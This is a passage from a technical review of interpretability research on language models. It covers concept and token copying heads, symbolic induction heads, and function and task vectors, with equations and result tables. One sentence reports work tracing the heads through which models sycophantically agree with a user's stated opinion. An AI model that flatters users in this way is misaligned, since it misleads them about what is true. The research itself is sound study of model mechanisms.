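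The separation is weaker in other models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also made it worse at copying nonsense. The result is weakest for Pythia-6.9b, where removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, and the paraphrases were poor. The researchers have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. Even in Llama-2-7b, the separation is weaker for single-token words.

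Concept heads seem to carry information that isn't specific to any one language. The researchers ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted the outputs of the top 80 concept heads into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the meaning of the output but not its language.

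Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, examined what these heads read from the residual stream. They summed the output-value matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b and used the result as a filter on the model's hidden states. They then tested analogies by arithmetic, such as whether Athens − Greece + China is closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80 per cent with the filter and 47 per cent without it. A filter made from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Pluralising nouns worked with either filter, which makes sense because a plural noun differs from the singular in both meaning and spelling.

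### From tokens to roles and back

Concept heads need a meaning to copy. A rule about made-up items offers none. Consider a prompt with three lines: "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and the unfinished "ks ixe". The pattern is A-B-A, so the next item should be "ks". Exact copying doesn't help, because "ixe" has not occurred before and nothing earlier in the text was followed by "ks" except a line break. (The separators between items do recur, but other items followed them.)

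Llama-3.1-70B gets 95 per cent of such problems right when the items are picked at random from its vocabulary. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains this with three kinds of head that work in sequence.

In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into roles. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. It copies mainly that token's position within its line, and very little about the token itself. The stream at the second "iac" then encodes something like "same as the first item", which is role A. The same happens at the second "ptest".

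Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict the next role. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third item of each finished line and copy its role. The model has now predicted that an A comes next, but not which token fills that role.

Retrieval heads in late layers turn the predicted role, A, back into a token. They match A against the items of the unfinished line, attend to "ks" and copy it. This only works if the position of "ks" already carries a label for role A. Yang and colleagues assume it does, based on earlier research into how models link names to attributes.

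They designed the main causal test so that heads carrying tokens would not show up in it. A second prompt uses the same items in an A-B-B pattern: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". The third item of each line is the same token as before, and the right answer is again "ks". Only the roles have changed, since "iac" now repeats the second item instead of the first. The experimenter copies a head's output at the third items from the second run into the first. If the head carries only the identity of the token, nothing should change. If it carries the role, the model should now treat the first prompt as A-B-B and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. The score is the shift in the model's preference:

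$$s=\left[z^*(\text{ixe})-z^*(\text{ks})\right]-\left[z(\text{ixe})-z(\text{ks})\right]$$

where $z$ is the score the model gives a token before the patch, and $z^*$ the score after it.

The shift appeared in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the explanation predicts. A companion test that kept the rule fixed and swapped the last two items had its effect in late layers, where the retrieval heads should be. In each case, fairly few heads were responsible. Their attention patterns also fit the explanation. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in A-B-A lines, and to the second in A-B-B lines.

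Ablation gave similar results. As Yang and colleagues removed the top-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, whereas in the control they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same effect. But the control removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, which were the least likely to matter. Random heads would have been a fairer comparison. Each ablation average is also based on only 20 prompts. I think the patching results are more convincing because they predict a particular wrong answer.

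The roles are not perfectly abstract. When the researchers compared the heads' outputs across prompts, the outputs grouped mainly by role, but those with the same token were also somewhat more alike than they would be if they encoded only the role. This extra information about the items could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

An extended version of the study covers 13 models from four families and adds analogies between strings of letters and between words. It found robust evidence for the three stages in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, but ambiguous evidence in GPT-2. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traced the stages in three model families while varying the number of worked examples. Patching in activations from runs with more examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts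 with no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one. Patches at the middle stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common, as one would expect if that stage operates on roles.

### One scheme or several kinds of head

All of these heads can be seen as finding an earlier position that corresponds to the current one and copying what belongs there. On this view, whether positions are matched by token, meaning or role would depend on what earlier layers have put into the residual stream.

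Olsson and colleagues favoured something like this, and offered two explanations of why their translation head also copies random text. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation, just as translating English into English means repeating it. Or the head may copy literally when its input is raw tokens, and more abstractly when its input comes from earlier layers that represent "cat" and "chat" similarly.

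Other evidence also points to a common scheme. In every model the dual-route study tested, a few heads ranked in the top 64 for both token copying and concept copying. The third-ranked token-copying head in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words, and the researchers suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether a token or a concept. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) treats induction heads as one case of a larger class of heads that find a word related to the current one and then attend to a neighbour of that word in the sentence structure. In ordinary induction, the relation would be identity and the neighbour would be the next token.

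The scheme also extends to n-gram heads, which require several preceding tokens to match instead of one. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found that transformers use these heads to pick up the rules of artificial languages from a prompt. Building n-gram heads into a transformer by hand lowered its perplexity on real text by 6.7 per cent, so longer matches are useful there too, but this does not show how much an ordinary model relies on them.

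The two kinds of copying share a scheme, but there is strong evidence that they use separate components. The ablations in Llama-2-7b removed one kind and left the other nearly intact. In Llama-3-70B, Yang and colleagues compared each head's score for symbolic induction with its prefix-matching score on random tokens, and found a correlation of only 0.13. If the same heads did both literal copying on random text and role copying on abstract rules, the correlation should have been far higher. Symbolic induction heads have much more in common with the heads behind function vectors.

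Copying meanings doesn't seem to depend on copying tokens either. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with no training signal from tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which made up 31.7 per cent of the text. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower than an ordinary model's. It was better than the ordinary model at translating words into English from seven of the eight languages tested, although only four of the differences were statistically significant and both models' accuracies were below 20 per cent. The training did not remove prefix matching entirely. One head still attended to the correct position almost every time, so the model may have kept the matching step and lost much of the copying step.

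Other heads handle meaning but don't fit the scheme very well. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) describes heads that attend to one word and raise the score of another word related to it by grammar or meaning, such as a verb's object. The test for these heads doesn't check whether the head found the first word by matching an earlier pattern. Another example is the heads that carry a user's stated opinion into a model's answer, which are not induction heads either. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that they do this even when the user describes the answer in words that share no tokens with it.

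Even a model that follows abstract rules correctly may have no symbolic induction heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on A-B-A and A-B-B patterns, with one finished example per prompt. The models developed symbol abstraction heads in their first layer, but neither of the other two kinds of head. They stored the two items of the unfinished line in separate parts of the residual stream, one for each role. Later layers gradually rotated these parts, depending on the rule, until the right item was in the part that determines the output. Webb also co-wrote the study that proposed the three stages, and the new paper suggests that a greater variety of rules may be needed to produce all of them. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*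 (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn and complete an abstract template.

Li and Webb also trained a network with only MLPs and no attention. They subtracted the average activation for one role, added the average for the other, and measured the flip rate, which is how often the model switches to the other rule's answer. The MLP network switched every time. This test is blunter than in a transformer because it changes the network's whole state rather than one position, and Li and Webb say that how the MLP implements the rule is still an open question. But the result suggests that following an abstract rule does not require copying by attention.

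Large models most plausibly contain several partly overlapping groups of heads that do similar jobs on different kinds of information. This strengthens the case for generality, though less than a single all-purpose copier would. Concept heads are used for translation, synonyms and antonyms, and their output also works in prompts in other languages, but they depend more on content than token heads, which copy nonsense as readily as English. Symbolic induction heads work with arbitrary items, but only when there is a pattern of roles to continue. None of these heads is a narrow rule tied to particular words, so all of them are hard to explain under the strong form of the heuristic-bundle account. A defender of that account could still call each one a rule for one kind of pattern, but this defends only the weak form.

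Good performance on abstract patterns does not by itself show which kind of mechanism a model has. Li and Webb trained transformers on two rules with a vocabulary of 100 tokens. The models solved new problems at least 95 per cent of the time, but their flip rate at that point was only 5 per cent, which suggests that they relied on statistics of particular tokens. With 500 tokens or more, the flip rate was close to 100 per cent. Keeping the vocabulary at 100 but raising the number of rules from two to ten brought the flip rate to 95 per cent.

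## How a function vector is extracted and what it does

The heads described so far copy something that the prompt already contains, whether a token, a meaning or a role. But if a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "fast" with "slow", and ends with "big", the answer, "small", is not in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites, and this information has to reach the last position, where the model produces its answer. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, a few attention heads carry it there. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector, and adding it to the residual stream makes the model produce antonyms without any examples.

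Todd and colleagues started with a simpler experiment on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. They averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average to the stream while the model processed a new word given alone. At layer 12 of 28, this made the model give the correct antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. The stream at that point must encode the task, but it also holds a lot of other information, so they looked for the heads that supply the task information.

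### The antonym task, step by step

The procedure begins with prompts that make the task clear. Each contains ten pairs of antonyms and then an eleventh word. Todd and colleagues keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, and use 100 of them. At the last token, a colon after which the answer should come, each of GPT-J's 448 heads adds a vector to the stream. They average these vectors for each head separately:

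$$\bar a_j^{\,t}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_j(p)$$

Here $a_j(p)$ is the output of head $j$ on prompt $p$, and $P_t$ is the set of prompts for task $t$. The last word differs between prompts, such as "big" in one and "early" in another, so averaging removes most of what depends on particular words and leaves what the head adds on antonym prompts in general.

Next, in 25 further prompts, they pair each example input with a random output, so that "hot" may go with "slow". These prompts have the same format and sorts of words, but they no longer demonstrate any rule, and the model is much less likely to answer correctly.

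They then run the model on a spoiled prompt and replace the output of one head with its average from the clear prompts. If that head carries the task, the right answer should become more likely. The causal indirect effect is the size of the gain:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(j\mid\tilde p)=P\!\left(y\mid\tilde p,\;a_j:=\bar a_j^{\,t}\right)-P\!\left(y\mid\tilde p\right)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the spoiled prompt and $y$ the right answer. If "small" has a probability of 0.05 on the spoiled prompt and 0.12 after the patch, the effect is 0.07.

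Todd and colleagues repeat this for every head, on 18 tasks that GPT-J can learn from examples, and average the results:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(j)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_t}\mathrm{CIE}(j\mid\tilde p)$$

That takes 448 × 18 × 25 patched runs, or about 200,000. Averaging over tasks favours heads that help with many of them, because a head that helped only with antonyms would have its score divided by 18.

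The function vector is the sum of the averages for the top-scoring heads, a set called $\mathcal A$:

$$v_t=\sum_{j\in\mathcal A}\bar a_j^{\,t}$$

GPT-J's set has ten heads, because adding more improved accuracy little on most tasks. Larger models have larger sets, up to 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B, which is about the same proportion. Each model's set is the same for every task. GPT-J's antonym and English-to-French vectors differ because the ten heads produce different outputs on the two kinds of prompt. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples, such as "cold" and "slow".

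Finally, they add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model:

$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+v_t$$

In GPT-J, the function vector is added at layer 9. The ten heads whose outputs it sums are in several different layers, but adding the sum at a single layer can work because neighbouring layers use the residual stream in similar ways.

### What the vector achieves

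The main test used six tasks: finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming the capitals of countries, translating English to French, forming past tenses and forming plurals. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query, with no examples. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Spoiled examples | Spoiled examples with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
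| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures cover only the queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples. GPT-J's 57.5 per cent is therefore the share of its few-shot ability that the vector restores, not its accuracy on all queries. When Todd and colleagues included the other queries, accuracy dropped only slightly on a few tasks. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was correct.

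Accuracy starts higher with spoiled examples because they still show what sort of answer the model should produce, and for some tasks the model can guess the rest. The zero-shot test is harder, and it also distinguishes the function vector from cruder alternatives. Adding the average of the whole residual stream raised GPT-J's accuracy on zero-shot prompts to only 9.5 per cent, while adding the function vector raised it to 57.5 per cent.

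The six tasks were somewhat easier than most. On 34 others, zero-shot accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had almost no effect on four tasks: lowercasing a word, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym and judging sentiment.

All these prompts still resemble question-and-answer exercises, so Todd and colleagues also tried other contexts. They wrote 20 alternative formats for GPT-J, and adding the vector raised average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2 to 40.0 per cent, though results varied a lot between formats. Then they put the query into ordinary sentences, such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". They added the vector at the end of the sentence and at each new token, and checked whether the right answer appeared within five tokens. Across five such sentences, GPT-J gave the antonym at most 2.7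 per cent of the time on its own and between 46 and 68 per cent of the time with the antonym vector. With the French vector, it gave the right translation in 42 to 51 per cent of cases for four of the sentences and 19 per cent for the other.

Adding a function vector can override the task stated in the prompt. GPT-J completed "The word injure can be understood as a synonym for" with "harm", but with "heal" when the antonym vector was added. The French translation vector sometimes made the model continue in French after translating the word, although the vector was extracted from single-word examples. With the capitals vector, the model continued a sentence about a visit to Italy by mentioning Rome.

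These results are good evidence that the vector works in new contexts, since it is extracted from lists of word pairs and also works in prose. They also show that the vector has a causal role, in the sense that adding it is often enough to make the model perform the task. They do not show that the model depends on those ten heads when it has real examples to learn from.

### Why the vector fails in late layers

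The vector works when added at early or middle layers, but has almost no effect when added near the end of the model. In Llama 2 70B, the effect drops after about layer 48 of 80. This suggests that the vector doesn't contain the answer itself. Additions to the residual stream persist, so an answer added late should work at least as well as one added early.

The vector cannot contain the answer, however, because it is the same for every query. Suppose it enters after the last layer, where a matrix $U$ turns the stream into a score for each token. Leaving out the rescaling step, the scores are

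$$U(h_L+v)=Uh_L+Uv$$

The term $Uv$ changes the scores by the same amounts for every query. It can raise the scores of all capital cities, but it can't favour Paris when the query is France and Rome when it is Italy. That difference has to come from $h_L$, which the model computed without any information about the task.

A single function vector can produce antonyms in both directions, which no fixed shift between word codes can do. Suppose adding $v$ to the code for "big" gave the code for "small", and adding $v$ to the code for "small" gave the code for "big". Adding $v$ twice would then lead back to the starting point, so $2v=0$, which means $v$ is zero and adding it changes nothing.

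Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers later computation instead of performing the task itself. Layers after the injection point combine it with the query to look up or compute the answer. If the vector is injected in the last few layers, too little computation remains for it to trigger.

Later work supports much of this but complicates the reason for the drop. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained vectors without using any heads' outputs and found that these still had some effect in late layers. Vectors trained for late layers pointed towards the words for the possible answers. Those trained for early layers did not, but later layers gradually rotated them towards these words. An extracted vector may therefore fail in late layers partly because it is in the wrong form for that depth and no layers are left to convert it.

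They also found that, on a film-review task, a single matrix could describe almost everything that later layers do to the vector. Taken literally, that would mean the vector has the same effect on every review. This may be enough for a task with only two answers. If the model already represents whether a review is positive, a shift towards both "positive" and "negative" makes it output the matching word. A constant shift can't explain how a model names the capital of each country, so the argument from 2023 still applies to tasks with many answers.

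Later attention heads produce much of the function vector's effect. A head that attends to the last position picks up the added vector along with everything else there and passes it through its output-value matrices. When Yang, Cho and colleagues computed this contribution for all later heads and injected the total in place of the original vector, they recovered much of the gain in accuracy. A version based on the MLPs recovered far less. Removing the 10% of later heads most involved in using the vector also hurt performance much more than removing a random 10%.

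A function vector is evidence that a model has a general way of selecting tasks, but the rules for carrying them out could still be narrow. For example, the vector that selects "capital of" could be selecting a store of separate associations, one for each country, even though the vector itself works in many contexts.

### The task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, discovered something very similar independently. The two papers appeared on the same day. Hendel and colleagues started from a question about learning. In machine learning, an algorithm normally uses training examples to choose the parameters of a function, then applies the function to new inputs without looking at the examples again. They asked whether in-context learning works like that too:

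$$T([S,x])=f\big(x;\,\mathcal A(S)\big)$$

On the left, the model $T$ receives the examples $S$ and the query $x$ together. On the right, a learning step $\mathcal A$ compresses the examples into a vector $\theta$, and an application step $f$ uses only $\theta$ and the query. (This $\mathcal A$ is unrelated to the set of heads above.) It is not obvious that the computation splits this way, because attention gives every layer access to both the examples and the query.

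To separate the steps, they assume that the early layers learn the task from the examples and the later layers apply it to the query. Take the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the answer is "Yellow". They replace "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", and save the entire hidden state at the last arrow after some layer $L$ as the task vector. Since "Corn" is not in this prompt, the vector cannot contain anything about it. They then run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the task vector. After that, the model has the query and the task vector but no examples.

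This procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the normal few-shot accuracy across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Without examples or a task vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent. Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by testing different layers on separate data. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all three LLaMA models, despite their different sizes.

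The vector also depended more on the task than on the prompt. In LLaMA 7B, 50 vectors were made for each task, each from different examples and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task formed a cluster and were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks.

In an ordinary run, however, the later layers can still look back at the examples. To find out whether they do, Hendel and colleagues made the examples and the vector disagree. They gave the model examples of one task and overwrote the state at layer $L$ with the vector for another:

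| Examples show | Vector is for | Accuracy on shown task, no injection | Accuracy on injected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly performed the injected task, even though every example in the prompt contradicted it. The two tasks were not quite on equal terms, because overwriting the state also deletes whatever information the last position had already gathered from the examples. The test does show that the later layers do not gather enough information again to restore the original task. This fits the idea that the model has finished most of its learning by layer $L$.

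Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple, that every answer is one token, and that their experiments do not show how the model forms or uses the vector.

A task vector is the entire residual stream state at one position, usually from a single prompt, and it replaces the state where it is inserted. A function vector contains only the average output of selected heads, and it is added to the existing state. The function vector therefore gives better evidence about which components carry the task, while the task vector tests more directly whether one position can hold everything the model needs for the task.

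Neither the task vector nor the function vector is consistently more accurate. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, tested both on the 18 tasks from Hendel and colleagues, using five of the original models. The task vector averaged 75.8 per cent and the function vector 48.2 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for prompts with no examples and 90.8 per cent for prompts with fifteen. The task vector kept 83 per cent of the few-shot accuracy, close to the 2023 result. The function vector did worse than a single worked example in the prompt, which gave 64.3 per cent. Yang, Cho and colleagues found the two almost equal in Llama 3.1 8B on a different set of tasks, at about 37 per cent each.

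### How several examples become one vector

Neither 2023 paper explained how the model combines its examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of them, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea on function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. Instead of averaging over many prompts, they summed the outputs of the function-vector heads on one prompt at a time. Then they blocked attention so that the last position could see only the query and one example, and extracted a separate vector $v_i$ for each example $i$. The full vector turned out to be close to a weighted sum:

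$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights depend on an example's position in the prompt and are the same for every prompt in a batch. Even so, the weighted sum accounted for at least 87.5 per cent of the variation in the full vectors on average. It also had most of the full vector's effect when injected into zero-shot prompts.

A weighted sum could be a poor way to learn if useless examples counted as much as useful ones. When the task is to capitalise words, an example whose word already has a capital is ambiguous, because it also fits plain copying. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, and found that the function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones. Replacing the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from clear examples removed this difference in attention, so it depends on how the model encodes each example and not only on where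 the head attends by default.

The preference became stronger when later examples could draw on earlier ones. This makes sense because an ambiguous pair looks uninformative only when compared with other pairs. The heads also tend to favour recent examples, but in ordinary prompts with ten clear examples, letting later examples draw on earlier ones spread the heads' attention more evenly.

### Improved methods of extraction

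GPT-J and the first LLaMA models are old, so the accuracy figures from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. The basic result has held up in newer models, but later researchers have changed nearly every step of the procedure.

Some changes concern the choice of heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) used no spoiled examples and scored heads by how much they helped on zero-shot prompts. In GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, the strongest heads were in the middle to late layers, somewhat deeper than Todd and colleagues had found, though the tasks also differed. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) distinguishes heads that support the right answer from heads that suppress it. Ranking heads by gain in the right answer would tend to leave out the suppressing heads, so the original vector may capture only part of what these heads do.

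Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found a much cheaper way to choose heads. They estimate what each head would typically add at a colon in ordinary text, and subtract this from its average output at the final colon of the task prompts:

$$r_j=\bar a_j^{\,t}-\hat a_j$$

The heads with the largest differences form the set. Selecting them this way requires only one run per prompt and no patching. The differences $r_j$ can also replace the average outputs when building the vector, which gives four combinations of selection method and vector type. The table gives their zero-shot accuracy in Gemma-2-2B, in per cent, with averages added.

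| Task | Heads chosen by patching, average output | Heads chosen by patching, difference | Heads chosen by difference, average output | Heads chosen by difference, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Capital | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tense | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Language of a country | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Currency | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |
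| Average | 38 | 58 | 42 | 39 |

The original method and the fully new one perform about equally on average, but have very different strengths. Using the original heads and subtracting the typical output gives the best average. A head's average output includes whatever it adds at any colon, and removing that seems to leave a cleaner signal, at least for these heads.

In this model, the two methods of choosing heads agreed on only two or three out of ten, and the new method chose heads several layers earlier. Both sets still gave good vectors for antonyms and past tenses. More than one set of heads can therefore produce a working function vector, and finding ten sufficient heads does not show that the task information passes through only those ten. In GPT-J, the methods agreed on four to seven heads and performed equally well.

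Adler and colleagues also tried GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. With the capitals vector, the model named a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. One would expect this if the vector raised the scores of all capitals and later layers failed to combine the vector with the query.

Other methods optimize the vector instead of extracting the one the model produces. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only the added vector until the model gives the right answers. When added at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a trained vector gave an average accuracy of 83.5 per cent over seven tasks, compared with 37.3 per cent for the function vector and slightly under 80 per cent for eight examples in the prompt. The function vector may have been at a disadvantage because the middle layer is deeper than Todd and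 colleagues recommend, but the trained vector did better at every layer.

Ding and colleagues added two trained vectors before the first layer, one to the tokens that directly introduce the answer and one to the rest of the prompt. Across the 18 tasks from 2023, this scored 91.5 per cent, slightly more than prompting with fifteen examples. The comparison favours training because it used up to 256 examples per task.

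High accuracy from a trained vector shows that a small, fixed addition can make a model perform a task, but not that the model makes the same addition when given examples, because training can find vectors that no prompt would produce. SITE, another method in the same comparison, provides better evidence on this point because it takes its values from the model's own activations on worked examples. It edits heads in every layer and reached 91.0 per cent accuracy. The model's activations therefore seem to contain enough information for nearly full performance, and the older methods probably lose some of it by adding a single vector at a single layer.

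Extraction methods usually need some correct answers to choose the heads or the layer. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses unlabelled queries instead.

### Models that also process images

Function vectors can also be extracted from models that take images as well as text. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two such models with about 4 billion parameters. Each image shows several objects, and the task is to name the one in a given relation to another, such as the object above the cup. Instead of shuffled labels, the spoiled prompts contain four examples that each show a different relation. As in text models, a small number of heads in the middle layers had most of the effect, and the researchers built each vector from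 the ten heads with the largest effects.

The extracted vectors worked about as well as examples, but both did poorly. On images of objects the researchers had not used before, Qwen3-VL was right 23.3 per cent of the time with the vector and 21.3 per cent with four examples. When Fu and colleagues trained the vector further on 1,000 images, with the model's weights fixed, accuracy rose to 72.2 per cent. A single vector for "above" can't store which object is above which in a new image, so Qwen3-VL must already have been able to work that out, and the examples in the prompt didn't get it to use that ability. OpenFlamingo improved only from 11.0 to 13.6 per cent after the same training, so it may lack the ability.

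An earlier method, Multimodal Task Vectors, averages head outputs over hundreds of examples, more than would fit into one prompt. According to *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026), a learning algorithm then selects the heads, and the stored averages replace their normal outputs on new images. This considerably improved accuracy on image classification and questions about images. The original task vector transfers less well. When Ding and colleagues tested it on the image model Idefics2, the model's accuracy stayed close to what it was without any examples.

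## What a function vector contains and where it fails

A function vector can make a model perform a task in prose that looks nothing like the prompts the vector came from, but this doesn't mean the vector is an abstract description of the task. The capitals vector might mainly raise the scores of capital cities, and the antonym vector might hold as much information about the prompts' layout as about opposites.

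### More than a list of likely answers

The quickest way to see what a function vector contains is to convert it into token scores as if it were the model's final residual stream. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* lists the highest-scoring tokens for several tasks. For the capitals vector they are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and for the plurals vector they include "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". The antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but are not typical answers. The French translation vector gives meaningless fragments.

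To find out whether these words account for the vector's effect, Todd and colleagues took the probabilities that the vector $v_t$ produces, kept only the top $k$ words, and searched for a new vector that produces the same probabilities:

$$\hat v_{t,k}=\arg\min_v\;\mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{t,k},\,D(v)\big)$$

$D$ is the decoding step, $Q_{t,k}$ is the shortened list of probabilities, and CE (cross-entropy) measures the mismatch. They then added the rebuilt vector to prompts without examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

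| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capital of a country | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

On four of the six tasks, the vector rebuilt from 100 words is about as useful as no vector. The rebuilt vectors matched the target probabilities closely, so the original must also contain information that barely affects its top words but that later layers use. Capitals are the exception, because a vector that favours capital cities in general seems to provide a good part of what the task requires.

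Rebuilding the vector from its scores for all 50,000 or so tokens works much better on the antonym and French tasks. But that many scores nearly determine a vector with a few thousand dimensions, so we can learn little about vocabulary from this result.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors describe tasks, it might be possible to build one for a new task out of others. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks, which were to repeat the first item, to repeat the last item, and to name the capital of the first item. They then combined them:

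$$v_{\text{last, capital}}^{*}=v_{\text{last, copy}}+v_{\text{first, capital}}-v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

The combined vector should make the model name the capital of the last item, here Paris. This works exactly if each vector is the sum of one part for which item to select and another for what to do with it. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel, leaving "last" and "capital".

The results for GPT-J, in per cent, cover all queries, including those the model gets wrong with examples:

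| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| First letter, capitalised | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Company behind a product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Capitalise | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| English to French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

The combined vector does better than ten worked examples on three tasks, so GPT-J must have been able to name the last country's capital far more often than it did when given examples. The combined vector also beats the vector extracted directly from examples of the task in every row but the last.

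The sum scores only 6 per cent on translation and not much better on antonyms. The extracted vectors also do poorly on these tasks, so the arithmetic may not be the main problem. But the cases that work are hard to explain if a function vector is an indivisible label for one task, so at least some vectors have parts that the model can use in new combinations.

### One concept in three formats

A model that represents "opposite" abstractly should represent it the same way whether the prompt lists word pairs or asks multiple-choice questions. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* with seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each concept appeared as English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions. They wrote 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations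 of concept and format, and used four models, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

They chose the function-vector heads by patching, as in the original procedure, but averaged the results over all the formats. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt had an average similarity of 0.90, even though they covered different concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple choice. Changing the multiple-choice prompts so that the answer was a word instead of a letter didn't remove this separation between formats.

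Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". The similarities alone do not rule out a shared part, however. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Two concepts in the same format then have a similarity of

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+1^2}=0.9$$

and the same concept in two formats has a similarity of

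$$\frac{1^2}{3^2+1^2}=0.1$$

These figures are close to the reported pattern, even though the concept part in this example is identical in every format. The researchers checked the three heads that ranked in the top ten in every format and found that their outputs for one concept were still nearly perpendicular between word pairs and multiple choice. But a large format part could also hide a small shared part within a single head. Subtracting each format's average before comparing the outputs would be a more direct test.

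Their patching experiments suggest that something can be shared between formats. They took a head's average output from prompts in one format and inserted it into a spoiled prompt in another. For Llama 3.1 70B, the table gives the largest gain in the right answer's probability from any one head, and how many of the five most effective heads were among the usual top five function-vector heads.

| Output taken from | Inserted into | Largest gain | Usual heads in top five |
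|---|---|---|---|
| French word pairs | English word pairs | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English word pairs | 0.23 | 3 |
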